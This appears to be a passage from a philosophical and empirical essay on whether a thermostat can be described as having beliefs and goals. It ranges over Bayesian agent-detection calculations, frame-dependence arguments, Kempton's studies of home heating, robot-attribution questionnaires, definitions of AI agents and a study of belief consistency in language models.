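| five cold steps, then five warm, with the last action as part of the context | 0.75 |
| a single error rate for the device in both contexts | 0.40 |

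The thermostat behaves the same way in every row. With 100 steps the agent description does better because its user has less to learn. Suppose somebody has watched the heating only in cold weather, when it came on ten times out of ten. If they treat it as a device, they have learned nothing about what it does in warm weather and can only give even odds. If they assume that it wants the hall at 20 °C, they have already learned that it rarely errs, and they give a probability of 11/12 that it will switch off in the first warm spell.

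Bennett wanted explanations by belief and desire to predict unfamiliar cases. The agent description has an advantage in doing so here because we put the device description at a disadvantage. In the last row of the table, we remove that disadvantage by considering the four possible switching rules for two contexts, weighting them equally, and giving each a single error rate, as we did for the agent. The probability of "agent" is then about 0.40 after both ten steps and a hundred. More evidence doesn't help distinguish the two descriptions, because the best rule and the best goal now make the same predictions.

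The dead band makes a bigger difference. Suppose we take twenty readings over one heating cycle: five below 19 °C, five in the band as the hall warms, five above 21 °C and five in the band as it cools. Inside the band the thermostat repeats its last action, and a device whose context includes its last action can capture this, giving M_d = 1/3600. An agent that wants only to keep the hall between 19 and 21 °C has no reason to prefer either action inside the band. Each of those ten readings therefore halves its score, and the probability of "agent" falls to about 0.05. If we change the goal to keeping the hall in that range *with as little switching as possible*, the agent should do exactly what the thermostat does, and the probability rises to 0.98. Engineers do include a dead band to reduce switching, but whether that purpose belongs to the thermostat or only to the engineers is an old dispute.

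When there are only two actions, the formula also, oddly, gives a system that thwarts a goal at every step the same score as one that serves it at every step, since C(10, 10) and C(10, 0) are both 1. If an electrician wires the thermostat backwards, so that the boiler runs only when the hall is too warm, "hold the hall at 20 °C" still gets 1/11. This happens because the formula averages over *all* error rates, including those of agents that almost always do the wrong thing. This equal scoring is also why adding the perverse fourth goal in the table raised the probability of "agent".

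The grid allows four moves, so the problem hardly arises there. If one move is best at each step, ten successes in a row are about 59,000 times as probable as ten errors, because each error could have been any of three moves. For the thermostat, we can repair the formula by allowing only error rates below one half. Ten successes are then 2,047 times as probable as ten failures, and the probability that the working thermostat is an agent rises from 0.52 to 0.69.

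### Beliefs that have to keep up with the evidence

The researchers assume that the agent in the grid knows where everything is, and treat only its goal as unknown. A second line of work concentrates on beliefs. It is easy to invent a belief for a machine at a single moment, but harder to invent one for every moment if each has to follow from the previous belief and from what the machine has sensed since, as Bayes' rule requires of a rational believer.

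Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, use a simple version of this requirement without probabilities. An observer assigns to each inner state x of the machine a set ψ(x) of ways the world might be, which are the possibilities that the machine supposedly has not ruled out. Suppose that the machine then takes action a, receives the sensor reading s and passes into state x′. The observer works out what a person who started with the belief ψ(x) could now conclude, and requires that

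update(ψ(x), a, s) ⊆ ψ(x′).

The new belief may be vaguer than the person's conclusion, because believers can forget, but it must not rule out anything the person would still consider possible.

A simplified hallway shows how this works. Let the temperature rise by one degree at each step when the boiler runs and fall by one degree when it doesn't. The contacts close at 19 °C, open at 21 and stay as they were at 20. We can then assign these beliefs:

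| Contacts | What the thermostat believes |
|---|---|
| closed | the hall is at 19 or 20 °C |
| open | the hall is at 20 or 21 °C |

When the contacts are closed, the boiler runs, and someone who believed that the hall was at 19 or 20 °C would expect it to be at 20 or 21 °C next. If the coil then registers 20 °C, the contacts stay closed, and the belief "19 or 20" includes that temperature. If it registers 21 °C, the contacts open, and the belief "20 or 21" includes that temperature. The open state passes the test in the same way. These beliefs also differ depending on whether the boiler is running or idle when the hall is at 20 °C, two cases that McCarthy's three sentences could not distinguish.

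The requirement rules out many other assignments. If we say that the thermostat believes the hall is at 18 °C whenever its contacts are closed, then after a minute of heating it should expect 19 °C, but its contacts are still closed, so its belief hasn't changed. We also can't say that whenever its coil is cold, it believes Napoleon won at Waterloo, unless we credit it with a bizarre theory that a hallway's temperature is evidence about the battle.

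Virgo and colleagues prove that any machine that regulates something can be assigned beliefs that pass the test. A machine regulates, in their sense, if it keeps itself and its surroundings within some set of good states indefinitely, given a suitable starting state. Their example is a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. In the proof, they take the combinations of machine state and room state from which regulation never fails, and assign each machine state the belief that the room is in one of the states paired with it in those combinations.

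This strong theorem has only a modest consequence because it applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so it is interpreted as having a single, unchanging belief, that the door and everything else are in one of the good states. Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. The thermostat has two beliefs that follow the temperature, so its interpretation is only slightly less trivial than the doorstop's. To decide whether that difference is enough to take the thermostat's beliefs seriously, we would need a measure of how trivial an interpretation is, which Virgo and colleagues do not yet have.

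*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes goals and beliefs together. It leaves open whether thermostats are true agents and considers only in what sense a thermostat behaves *as if* it were one. An observer imagines an environment where an event called success may occur at any step, and supposes the machine believes it is in that environment and wants success to occur at least once. The attribution is permissible if the machine's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of success in the imagined environment.

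We can make such an attribution to any machine. If the machine's behaviour contains no randomness, we can also always imagine an environment in which that exact behaviour is the only optimal one. For example, we can suppose the hallway thermostat believes that a single departure from its switching rule would make success permanently impossible. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real agent this way would ever be useful, but nothing in the behaviour contradicts the explanation. They present the result as a challenge to attempts to detect agents from their behaviour, such as the Bayesian approach of Orseau and colleagues.

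The challenge is fair, but it doesn't refute the Bayesian approach. An observer can give contrived goals a very low weight, or leave them off the list, as in the grid experiments. The choice of description then depends on these weights, and the theorem shows that behaviour alone can't determine them.

McGregor and colleagues also found that the attributed beliefs need not update in the ordinary way. Suppose someone has probably locked the front door, but can't remember and wants to be sure it is locked. If the door is locked, going back makes no difference, so it makes sense to act as though it isn't. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to succeed at least once, and which can't tell whether it already has, should act as though it hasn't. One can always describe such a machine by a version of Bayes' rule that takes into account both what it sensed and the assumption that it has not yet succeeded.

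Even this can fail for a machine with too little memory. In a well-known puzzle, a driver must leave the motorway at the second exit, but can't tell the exits apart or remember passing one. The driver's best policy is to turn off at random, and McGregor and colleagues show that no attribution of beliefs that update by their rule fits this policy. A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that their framework determines which beliefs are permissible but not which are better. Dennett's idea was that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others.

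### The broken thermostat

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system counts as an agent unavoidably depends on the observer's choices. One of their examples is a broken thermostat that outputs 20 °C whatever happens in the room. One can say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20 °C and that it never fails to pursue it. They add that a rock can be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

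The worked calculation gives a similar result. If the contacts of the hallway thermostat have welded shut, the heating is on at all ten steps. With the same three goals and the original formula, this thermostat is an agent with probability 0.69, compared with 0.52 for the working one. "As hot as possible" fits its behaviour perfectly, and "as cold as possible" scores just as well because the heating works against that goal at every step. If we allow only error rates below one half, the broken and working thermostats get the same probability. The calculation gives the verdict most people would want only if "hold the hall at 20 °C" is the only goal on the list. The broken thermostat is then an agent with probability 0.01, but we would be choosing that list because we know what thermostats are for.

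Abel and colleagues start from a common account on which an agent must meet four conditions, and argue that each depends on a choice that the observer makes:

- **It has a boundary.** We can draw the line around the thermostat alone or around the thermostat and the boiler.
- **It is the source of its own actions.** Whether the thermostat starts the boiler, or the cold air does so by way of the thermostat, depends on which causes we include in our description.
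- **It has a goal.** Every pattern of behaviour fits some goal, including the empty goal of a system to which all outcomes are equally good, so we need a further principle to pick out the meaningful ones.
- **It adapts.** The thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but the rule connecting them never changes, and we can count either fact as the relevant one.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a *reference frame* and conclude that something can be an agent only relative to one. The term comes from physics, where a passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the platform. But physicists also have rules for converting speeds between frames, so observers on the train and the platform can agree about everything that happens. Abel and colleagues have no comparable rules yet, and say the next step is to define a frame precisely. They also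 call the choices arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports. A choice can be necessary without all the options being equally good, and Dennett held this view about the choice to take the intentional stance.

Some of the choices can be tested. If "it wants 20 °C" predicts next month's heating better than "it wants as much heat as possible", that is a reason other than taste to prefer it. Once an engineer and a householder agree on the boundary, the goals, their weights and the record, they will calculate the same result. But no record of temperatures can show whether fitting a goal in this sense is enough for *wanting* something. Searle would have denied that it is, whatever the result. *A Matter of Time* (2026) raises the same doubt about agency. It groups the thermostat with flames, hurricanes and cells, all of which show stable or recurring behaviour, and objects that the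 concept of agency would no longer distinguish anything if it applied wherever an observer could identify a preferred state. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), the results of modelling agents from outside may also vary with the level of agency that the observer assumes.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude, much as Abel and colleagues do, that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They criticise a measure that treats a choice as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it by assuming it serves the goal best. Their standard example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, and the measure cannot distinguish a mouse that is searching hard from one that is wandering about.

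Something similar happens if someone cuts the wires between the thermostat and the boiler. Neither of the thermostat's actions now affects the hall, so both are equally good for any goal about temperature. Under the original formula, the probability that the thermostat is an agent drops from 0.52 to 0.003, although its contacts open and close just as before. McCarthy wanted to say that such a thermostat still knows when the room is too cold. We can say so if we give the agent the false belief that the boiler is still connected and calculate its best actions from that belief. The probability then returns to 0.52. We have to attribute goals and beliefs together, and many combinations fit the record.

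Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely we should specify a goal, such as whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. For the thermostat, no number of readings would favour "hold the hall at 20 °C" over "hold the coil at 20 °C" as long as the hall and the coil were equally warm.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can find a machine's goal by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the goals are not inside the networks, since those numbers fully determine what each network does, and anyone could identify its task by running it. Their other argument is stronger. A mouse may be looking for something yellow without any inner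 state that specifies cheese, so what it is looking for depends partly on its surroundings. Similarly, a thermostat's lever specifies the number 20 but not what should be at 20 °C.

### Classifying machines by how they process information

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. They propose to examine how a system transforms its input, and distinguish three classes:

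| Class | How input I becomes output R, apart from noise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | R = αI, where α does not depend on I | a simple resistor |
| II | R = 𝒯[I], where the transformation 𝒯 is fixed but may involve memory | a memristor, whose resistance depends on past current |
| III | R = 𝒯ₜ[I], where 𝒯ₜ changes with the system's own past output | a memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity |

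According to Kagan and colleagues, only a system in Class III can be an agent, though being in Class III is not enough to make it one. They simulated one system from each class and plotted output against input. The Class I system gave straight lines. The ordinary memristor traced a loop, because the same input produced different outputs depending on what had come before, and the adaptive memristor traced a loop that slowly drifted. These tests are useful because researchers can apply them to a circuit or a culture of brain cells without first deciding what its goals are.

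Kagan and colleagues' scheme goes wrong in its example of Class I, a thermostat. The simulated thermostat switches between two settings on a fixed schedule, whatever its input, so it is a timer and would run the boiler as often in July as in January. Kagan and colleagues also say that in Class I one can work out the input from the output, apart from noise, but knowing that the heating is on doesn't tell anyone whether the hall is at 12 or 18 °C. They list "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II, although bang-bang control is an engineer's name for on/off control. The hallway thermostat belongs in Class II by their own test, because its dead band would make a plot of its output against its input show a loop.

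An ordinary thermostat fails their condition for agency in either class, so the mistake does not change their verdict on it. The boundary that matters is between Class II and Class III, and it depends on what we count as the system's rule and what we count as its state. The sensitivity of their adaptive memristor changes over time, but according to fixed equations. If we treat the sensitivity as part of the memristor's state, the memristor follows a fixed rule and belongs in Class II. The same is true of a heating controller that learns to leave the boiler off on bright mornings. A householder who watches only the boiler sees its rule change over several weeks, while an engineer who counts the stored records as part of the controller's state sees one unchanging program.

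## Which description do people use in practice, and does it serve them?

People set a thermostat according to a rough idea of how the heating works, which they have usually picked up by living with it, rather than by calculating which description fits it best. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, studied these ideas through general interviews about energy with 30 Michigan households and eight narrower interviews about warmth and thermostats with 12 people.

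Kempton found two theories of how a thermostat works. In the *feedback theory*, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off, and the furnace burns at the same rate whenever it is on. In the *valve theory*, the thermostat works like a tap, so a higher setting produces more heat per minute. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared the thermostat to a car's gas pedal. If he was cold, he might turn the dial up high for a while, then back down, although he had a "Calvinist or Puritan feeling" that this was sinful. He thought a house stays at a steady temperature because the person at the dial balances the heat coming in against the heat escaping.

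Bill also remembered his parents' furnace turning on and off at night with nobody near it. To explain this, he worked out during the interview that some thermostats might measure the temperature. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had soon forgotten the idea and had probably gone back to his old habits.

Two of the 12 people held the valve theory in full and at least three more held part of it. Kempton also cites a survey of 38 households in Wales, in which 62% said a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. Among 43 students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have set the dial above the temperature they wanted, depending on which questions came first. From these figures he estimated that 25 to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. This is a rough guess from small samples, and the proportion may differ elsewhere. *Case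 studies of mental models in home heat control* found that people in British homes had ideas of the thermostat that fitted the feedback theory, but inaccurate ideas of the heating system as a whole.

Kempton also looked for signs of the two theories in behaviour. Automatic devices had recorded the thermostat settings of 26 New Jersey townhouses every hour for two years. In one house, the setting changed mainly when people got up, came home, ate or went to bed. In another, somebody moved the dial at least once an hour during the day, and the settings ranged from 61 to 85 °F. Kempton suggests the second family held the valve theory, but he had no interviews with either family, and he admits that frequent changes could also come from a quarrel about how warm the house should be.

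### How a false theory can guide a household

The valve theory is wrong about an ordinary thermostat, which is only a switch. It still gives good advice surprisingly often.

| Question | Valve theory | Simple feedback theory | In an ordinary house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a higher setting heat the air faster? | yes | no | no |
| Will someone coming in from the cold feel warm sooner with the dial set high? | yes | no | often yes |
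| Should one turn the dial up in colder weather? | yes | no | sometimes |
| Does a lower setting at night save fuel? | yes | unclear | yes |
| Will the house stay warm if nobody touches the dial? | only while the weather is steady | yes | yes, near the thermostat |

A person who has just come in still feels cold when the air reaches the right temperature, because their clothes, the walls and the furniture are still cold. Heating the air above that temperature for a while helps. In cold weather, draughts and uneven heating can leave some rooms chilly even when the room with the thermostat is at the set point, so turning up the dial can be sensible.

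Whether a lower setting saves fuel matters most for the household's budget. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no point in turning down the heating from 65 to 55 °F, since the furnace would have to warm up everything in the house again. His theory of the thermostat was the better one, but he didn't account for how houses lose heat. If it is 35 °F outside, a house at 55 loses heat about a third more slowly than a house at 65. Reheating takes extra fuel, but this only makes up for the fuel saved while the house cooled, and the cooler house has lost less heat in the meantime. Someone who thinks of the thermostat as a valve reaches the right conclusion without considering heat loss, because they assume a lower setting uses less gas.

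The valve theory also has drawbacks. It encourages people to adjust the dial needlessly, and those who turn it up high may forget to turn it down. But Kempton estimated that changes in how Americans used their thermostats had been saving about $5 billion a year since the oil embargo of 1973, so he worried that converting everyone to the feedback theory might do harm if some of them then reasoned like the husband.

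Whether the valve theory is true also depends on the furnace. In the blog post *thermostats mental models and physics* (2013), a homeowner whose furnace has a gas valve that can open partway remarks that the theory is making a comeback. If such a furnace burns harder when the room is further below the set point, a higher setting can heat the room faster.

In Kempton's interviews, people with the feedback theory also used mentalistic descriptions. They said things like the thermostat "feeling it is too cold", and a Michigan farmer said of the heating that "she'll kick off automatically" once the house is warm. Kempton inferred that they pictured the thermostat as a little person with a switch. The mentalistic picture therefore went with the more accurate mechanical theory in these interviews. This makes sense, because something that feels the cold must be sensitive to the room's temperature,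 which the valve theory leaves out. But the picture has to include the switch. If we say only that the thermostat *wants* the hall at 30 °C, we might expect it to try harder than if it wanted 20 °C, and we would turn up the dial for the same reason as Bill.

Bill's valve theory is false but useful, like the electrician's talk of what lightning wants. The same could be true of talk about what a thermostat thinks, Dennett's "handy crutch". The valve theory does not refute Dennett's view of belief, though, because it fails whenever the furnace switches itself off in the night and so does not predict reliably enough to meet his standard.

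### A questionnaire about a robot

Kempton had to infer people's theories from conversation, but Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, asked people to choose between the two kinds of description. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 scenarios, each made up of three photographs of iCub, a humanoid robot. Below the photographs were a mechanistic sentence and a mentalistic one, with a slider between them. In one scenario, iCub leans towards its opponent's cards while the opponent looks away. The two descriptions were that iCub was trying to cheat and that it was unbalanced for a moment.

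People answered on a slider that ran from 0 (fully mechanistic) to 100 (fully mentalistic) and started at 50. The average answer was 40.73, mildly mechanistic, and averages for single scenarios ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. Of the 89 people unfamiliar with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it. Their individual answers tended towards one end of the scale or the other, so an average near 40 reflects a mixture of definite choices more than indecision.

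Marchesi and colleagues stress that the average is significantly above 0, but an average of 0 would require everybody to choose the extreme mechanistic answer every time. The spread between scenarios is more informative. The 11 scenarios with one human in the photographs averaged about 54, while the 21 with none averaged about 35. Marchesi and colleagues concluded that the number of people in the photographs did not explain patterns in the answers, but they tested which answers vary together, not how the scenario averages differ. The presence of a person may not be the cause of the difference, since the two scenarios with two humans averaged only 29 and the sentences also varied between scenarios. Whatever the cause, the questionnaire's overall score depends heavily on which scenarios it contains.

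It is also unclear how mechanistic the mechanistic sentences are. Before the study, 14 people with philosophy degrees rated draft sentences from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2 and the mechanistic ones 4.3, close to the middle. Marchesi and colleagues then revised 15 pairs, but *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) finds the problem in the final version as well. When iCub hands a girl a ball, the mechanistic option is that it "tracked the girl's hand movements". Datteri argues that tracking something involves an inner representation of where it is, which is arguably a mental state.

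Datteri's main objection is that the questionnaire covers only half of the intentional stance, because it asks about mental states and not about rationality. One can ascribe beliefs and desires to a machine without expecting it to act rationally on them. For example, Anna might think that the thermostat closes its contacts whenever it believes the hall is too cold, as a fixed rule and not because this is sensible. If it were wired to an air conditioner, she would expect it to go on cooling a cold hall, whereas someone who thinks it rational would expect it to stop. Datteri suggests that many people may see robots as Anna sees the thermostat, and calls this a mentalistic design stance. One can also expect a device to do whatever serves its goal without ascribing any mental state to it. In Datteri's example, a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room within a certain temperature range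 without desiring to do so.

No other questionnaire has become standard. Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for sound ways to measure whether people ascribe mental states to humanoid robots, and only 11 qualified for their review.

### When people turn to mental terms

How people describe a device depends partly on how it moves. Datteri describes a 2007 experiment in which Terada and colleagues used a motorised wheelchair, which has no face or limbs. The experimenters explained Dennett's three stances to the participants and asked which they preferred. People favoured the intentional stance more when the wheelchair reacted to events than when it moved back and forth on a regular cycle. The two conditions resemble a thermostat and a timer. However, the result is hard to interpret because Terada and colleagues do not report how they described the intentional stance.

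How hard a thing is to predict also affects how people describe it. In an experiment by Barrett and Johnson, people who could not control moving marbles used more intentional language about them than people who could. In a different study, people rated an unpredictable dog as more humanlike than a predictable one. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, point out that the people without control of the marbles may have talked more overall, and that the dogs may have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness. They therefore varied how unpredictable people thought a thing was. In four studies, people ascribed more of a mind to a thing when it seemed less predictable. In a fifth, offering people a reward for accurate predictions had the same effect.

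Nicholas Epley, one of the researchers, gives an example in Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*. When a car starts, its driver thinks nothing of it, but when it doesn't start, "then you give it a mind" and get angry at it. This is nearly the opposite of Dennett's advice to turn to the physical stance when a machine is faulty. If a boiler stops working because of a corroded contact, calling it spiteful is the description least likely to help its owner find the fault.

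The evidence from robots is mixed on whether ignorance of the mechanism has a similar effect. In the iCub study, the 17 people with some experience of robots averaged 36.69 and the rest 41.50, a difference that could be due to chance. High-school students gave more mentalistic answers to the questionnaire after a lecture on how robots work and what they are for. A lecture may teach people what a robot can sense and do without making its next move easier to predict.

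Waytz and colleagues also review evidence that people more readily ascribe humanlike minds to things that look or move like humans, and that lonely people more readily ascribe them to their gadgets. An owner's loneliness doesn't affect whether a thermostat has beliefs, so how often people use mentalistic descriptions is poor evidence about which machines have minds.

### What a speaker believes, and what the listener can predict

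People who use mental terms may not mean them literally. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, separate four questions that researchers often conflate: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to them, and whether doing so helps people predict what robots will do. Viewers say Donald Duck is angry with the chipmunks who steal his popcorn, though they know he has no feelings. Similarly, someone who has just described a robot in mental terms may deny that it has a mind when a researcher asks. People's choice of terms also depends on the options they are given. In one experiment that Thellman and Ziemke cite, people who could say that a robot either "identified" or "knew" the location of a box preferred to avoid the mental term "knew".

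Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, distinguishes several views that a person might hold while talking about a robot's mind. Applied to Anna's remark that the thermostat thinks the hall is cold, they are:

- **Realism:** it really has this belief.
- **Eliminativism:** it has no mental states.
- **Reductionism:** something non-mental, such as the position of the coil, makes the remark true.
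- **Fictionalism:** the remark is true only within a story, like Donald Duck's anger.
- **Agnosticism:** Anna has no view on the matter.

Datteri treats instrumentalism separately because it is a decision to use talk of beliefs to make predictions, not a view about whether the beliefs exist. Anna could say the same words, or move a slider to the same place, in any of these cases. Datteri nevertheless rejects Thellman and Ziemke's claim that people can attribute mental states without taking a position on whether they are real. In his view, attributing a belief to a robot is the same as believing that the robot has it. The two sides disagree partly about the word "attribute", but they agree that what people say is an unreliable guide to what they believe.

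Thellman and Ziemke found in 2019 that researchers had hardly tested whether mental terms improve people's predictions. In the last study by Waytz and colleagues, thinking of a thing in human terms made it *seem* more predictable and easier to understand. Bill's theory probably made the heating seem understandable too.

Thellman and Ziemke propose using false-belief tasks, which psychologists developed for studying children. A participant sees an object move while another character is away, and must predict where the character will look for it. Only someone who considers the character's false belief will get the answer right. The method suits a robot whose workings the participant doesn't know, but it would show little about whether people attribute beliefs to a thermostat. If a participant knows that the hall is cold and that an oven behind the wall is warming the coil, she may correctly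 predict that the boiler will stay off, whether she reasons that the thermostat "thinks" the hall is warm or only that the coil is warm.

Datteri recommends an experiment with infants as a model for testing expectations of rationality. One group of 12-month-olds repeatedly saw a ball curve around an obstacle to reach a certain point. Another group saw the ball take the same path with the obstacle out of the way, so there was no reason for the detour. When the obstacle was gone, the infants in the first group were more surprised if the ball still curved than if it went straight, so they seem to have expected it to take the sensible route. Datteri accepts the original researchers' view that the infants took the intentional stance, but his own remark about thermostats suggests a more modest reading, that they attributed a goal to the ball but no beliefs.

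To isolate the effect of wording, researchers need to change the description of a machine while keeping its behaviour the same. *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this. A simulated wheeled robot drives to a shelf in a bookshop, and a language model explains the journey in terms of beliefs and intentions, purposes, or low-level operations. When the robot is set to the mentalistic style and asked for its position, it answers, "I believe I'm currently positioned at (-0.72, -0.62)". The coordinates would be just as useful for predicting its route without "I believe". The word "believe" would become informative if the robot's estimate of its position could be wrong and the listener had to predict where it would then go.

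## What has the thermostat been used to show about AI systems?

Writers on AI have used thermostats and similar devices to decide what counts as an "agent", to argue about whether language models have beliefs, and to ask which descriptions of a system will still hold in new conditions. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are networks of billions of adjustable numbers. Their makers train them first to predict the next word in existing text, and then to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Unlike a thermostat, which can't put into words any beliefs it might have, a chatbot can easily produce sentences beginning "I believe".

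### Where definitions of an agent begin

In *Agent-Oriented Programming* (1993), Yoav Shoham proposed that programmers describe the parts of a computer system by their beliefs, abilities and commitments. He called a part an agent if somebody chooses to describe it this way, so anything can be one. A light switch, for example, can be described as a very cooperative agent that can pass current at will and does so exactly when it believes we want it to, and we tell it what we want by flicking it. Shoham thought this description was coherent but gained us nothing, because we already have a simpler, mechanistic one.

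Searle had mentioned light switches to show what McCarthy's view would imply. Shoham accepted that implication. But if a thing is an agent whenever someone chooses to describe it as one, we learn nothing about a program when someone calls it an agent.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook also defines an agent broadly, as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment" and acting on it (2020 edition, quoted in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, 2025). The textbook divides agents into five kinds. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) calls the thermostat a standard example of the simplest kind. Heating controllers can also illustrate the other four.

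| Kind of agent | How it chooses what to do | A heating controller of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | applies fixed rules to what it senses now | a thermostat |
| Model-based reflex | also keeps track of things it can't sense at the moment | one that remembers which rooms it has already heated |
| Goal-based | works out which actions would achieve an aim | one that calculates when to start so that the hall is warm by seven |
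| Utility-based | scores the likely outcomes and picks the best | one that also weighs warmth against the price of gas |
| Learning | improves with experience | one that learns to leave the boiler off on bright mornings |

Strictly, the hallway thermostat doesn't fit the first row, because between 19 and 21 °C its behaviour depends on what it did last. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also gives the thermostat as an example of agency. It classes the device as reactive, with no model of its own, because the design already accounts for the physics of temperature.

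Other recent definitions of "agent" exclude the thermostat. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) argues that the word is now so broad that researchers can't compare their results and governments may base rules on poor definitions. Bent requires an agent to measurably affect its environment, keep track of the environment's state, and plan several steps ahead in pursuit of goals that adapt to circumstances. Bent doesn't discuss thermostats, but the hallway thermostat fails the last requirement because it has a fixed target and never plans.

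Bent defends a minimum standard on practical grounds and takes its requirements from recurring themes in earlier definitions. This gives no independent reason to think that a fixed target rules out agency. A chess program has one fixed target, checkmate, and plans many moves ahead to reach it. Bent also counts an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, although it has only one objective, so planning seems to matter more than changing goals.

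Adlam and colleagues require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to work out what each possible action would lead to, and be able to reliably choose the action with the highest expected utility. A thermostat does not meet this requirement, because it never compares two actions. In their example of an agent that does, someone deciding whether to walk to work thinks there is an 80% chance of rain. If exercise adds 5 points and getting wet subtracts 10, walking is worth −5 in the rain and 5 otherwise. Its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, so she should take the bus if that is worth more than −3.

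They argue for this definition but don't claim it is the only correct one. They are interested in the kind of agency people show when they deliberate. They also argue that in any complex setting, an agent could not replace its model with a stored list of the best action for every situation, because the list would be impossibly long. A thermostat's list has only three lines, which explains why it works perfectly well without a model.

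Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, explicitly excludes the thermostat for a more specific reason. Ferreira requires five elements, one of which is an appraisal of how much a situation matters. The appraisal must draw on something the system keeps beyond its current input, and it must weigh the situation rather than apply a fixed test. A thermostat only compares a temperature with a threshold, and Ferreira says storing the threshold is not enough.

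This exclusion follows from a stipulated definition, and someone who counts thermostats as agents could reject the requirement. Ferreira's purpose gives the exclusion some support, because the paper is about personal assistants that must judge when to interrupt their users, and a device that always switches at the same temperature makes no such judgement. But a heating controller that predicted how cold each member of the family would be, and weighed this against the cost of gas, would seem to make a modest appraisal. Ferreira's definition therefore probably excludes ordinary thermostats but includes a controller of this kind.

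A chatbot with no lasting memory also falls short of being a minimal agent. It may refuse a harmful request or ask what somebody meant, but Ferreira says it bases these decisions on the current conversation alone. Adding memory and the ability to use other software is enough to make it a minimal agent, if they affect how it weighs its options.

### Language models and Dennett's test

A chatbot seems to have a better claim to beliefs than a thermostat, whether or not it is an agent. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold the boldest version of this view. Their "Whole Hog Thesis", quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), is that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, on a par with humans, that can know, believe and desire things.

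A more cautious argument starts from Dennett's criterion. The thermostat does poorly on it because its switching rule predicts everything it does without mentioning beliefs. We have no such rule for a language model. "It predicts the next word" is a fair description of how its makers first train it, but we can't use that description to predict whether the model will advise a patient to have a medical test. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems is at least good evidence that they have agency.

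In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how useful it is to ascribe beliefs to nine language models. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. In each case, they asked a model 16 questions that depended on the same unknown fact, such as whether the patient had the disease. In three of the questions they asked how likely the fact was to be true, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet.

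If the model has a belief about the patient, a single number z, its degree of belief that the patient is ill, should account for all 16 answers. For each yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)). The positive β means that the model becomes more likely to say yes as z rises. They fitted α and β for each question on one set of cases. Then, in new cases, they estimated z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

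Suppose we infer from a model's stated probabilities that z is 0.3. A bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise is worth 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points on average, so the model should accept it. If the bet wins only 2 points, it is worth −0.1 points on average, and the model should refuse it.

For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also accurate for areas and ways of posing a decision that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the formula. The weaker models were much less predictable. The degree of belief at which they said yes was often higher for a bet than for a question about costs, even when the odds made the two equivalent.

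We couldn't run this experiment on a thermostat, because it has only one output, so there is no second answer to predict from the first. Its supposed belief that the hall is too cold only closes the contacts. A language model's estimate that a patient is ill affects its bets, medical advice and stated probabilities. This one description covers varied behaviour, which is what Bennett thought belief talk should do, although one could dispute whether different sentences are different kinds of output in his sense.

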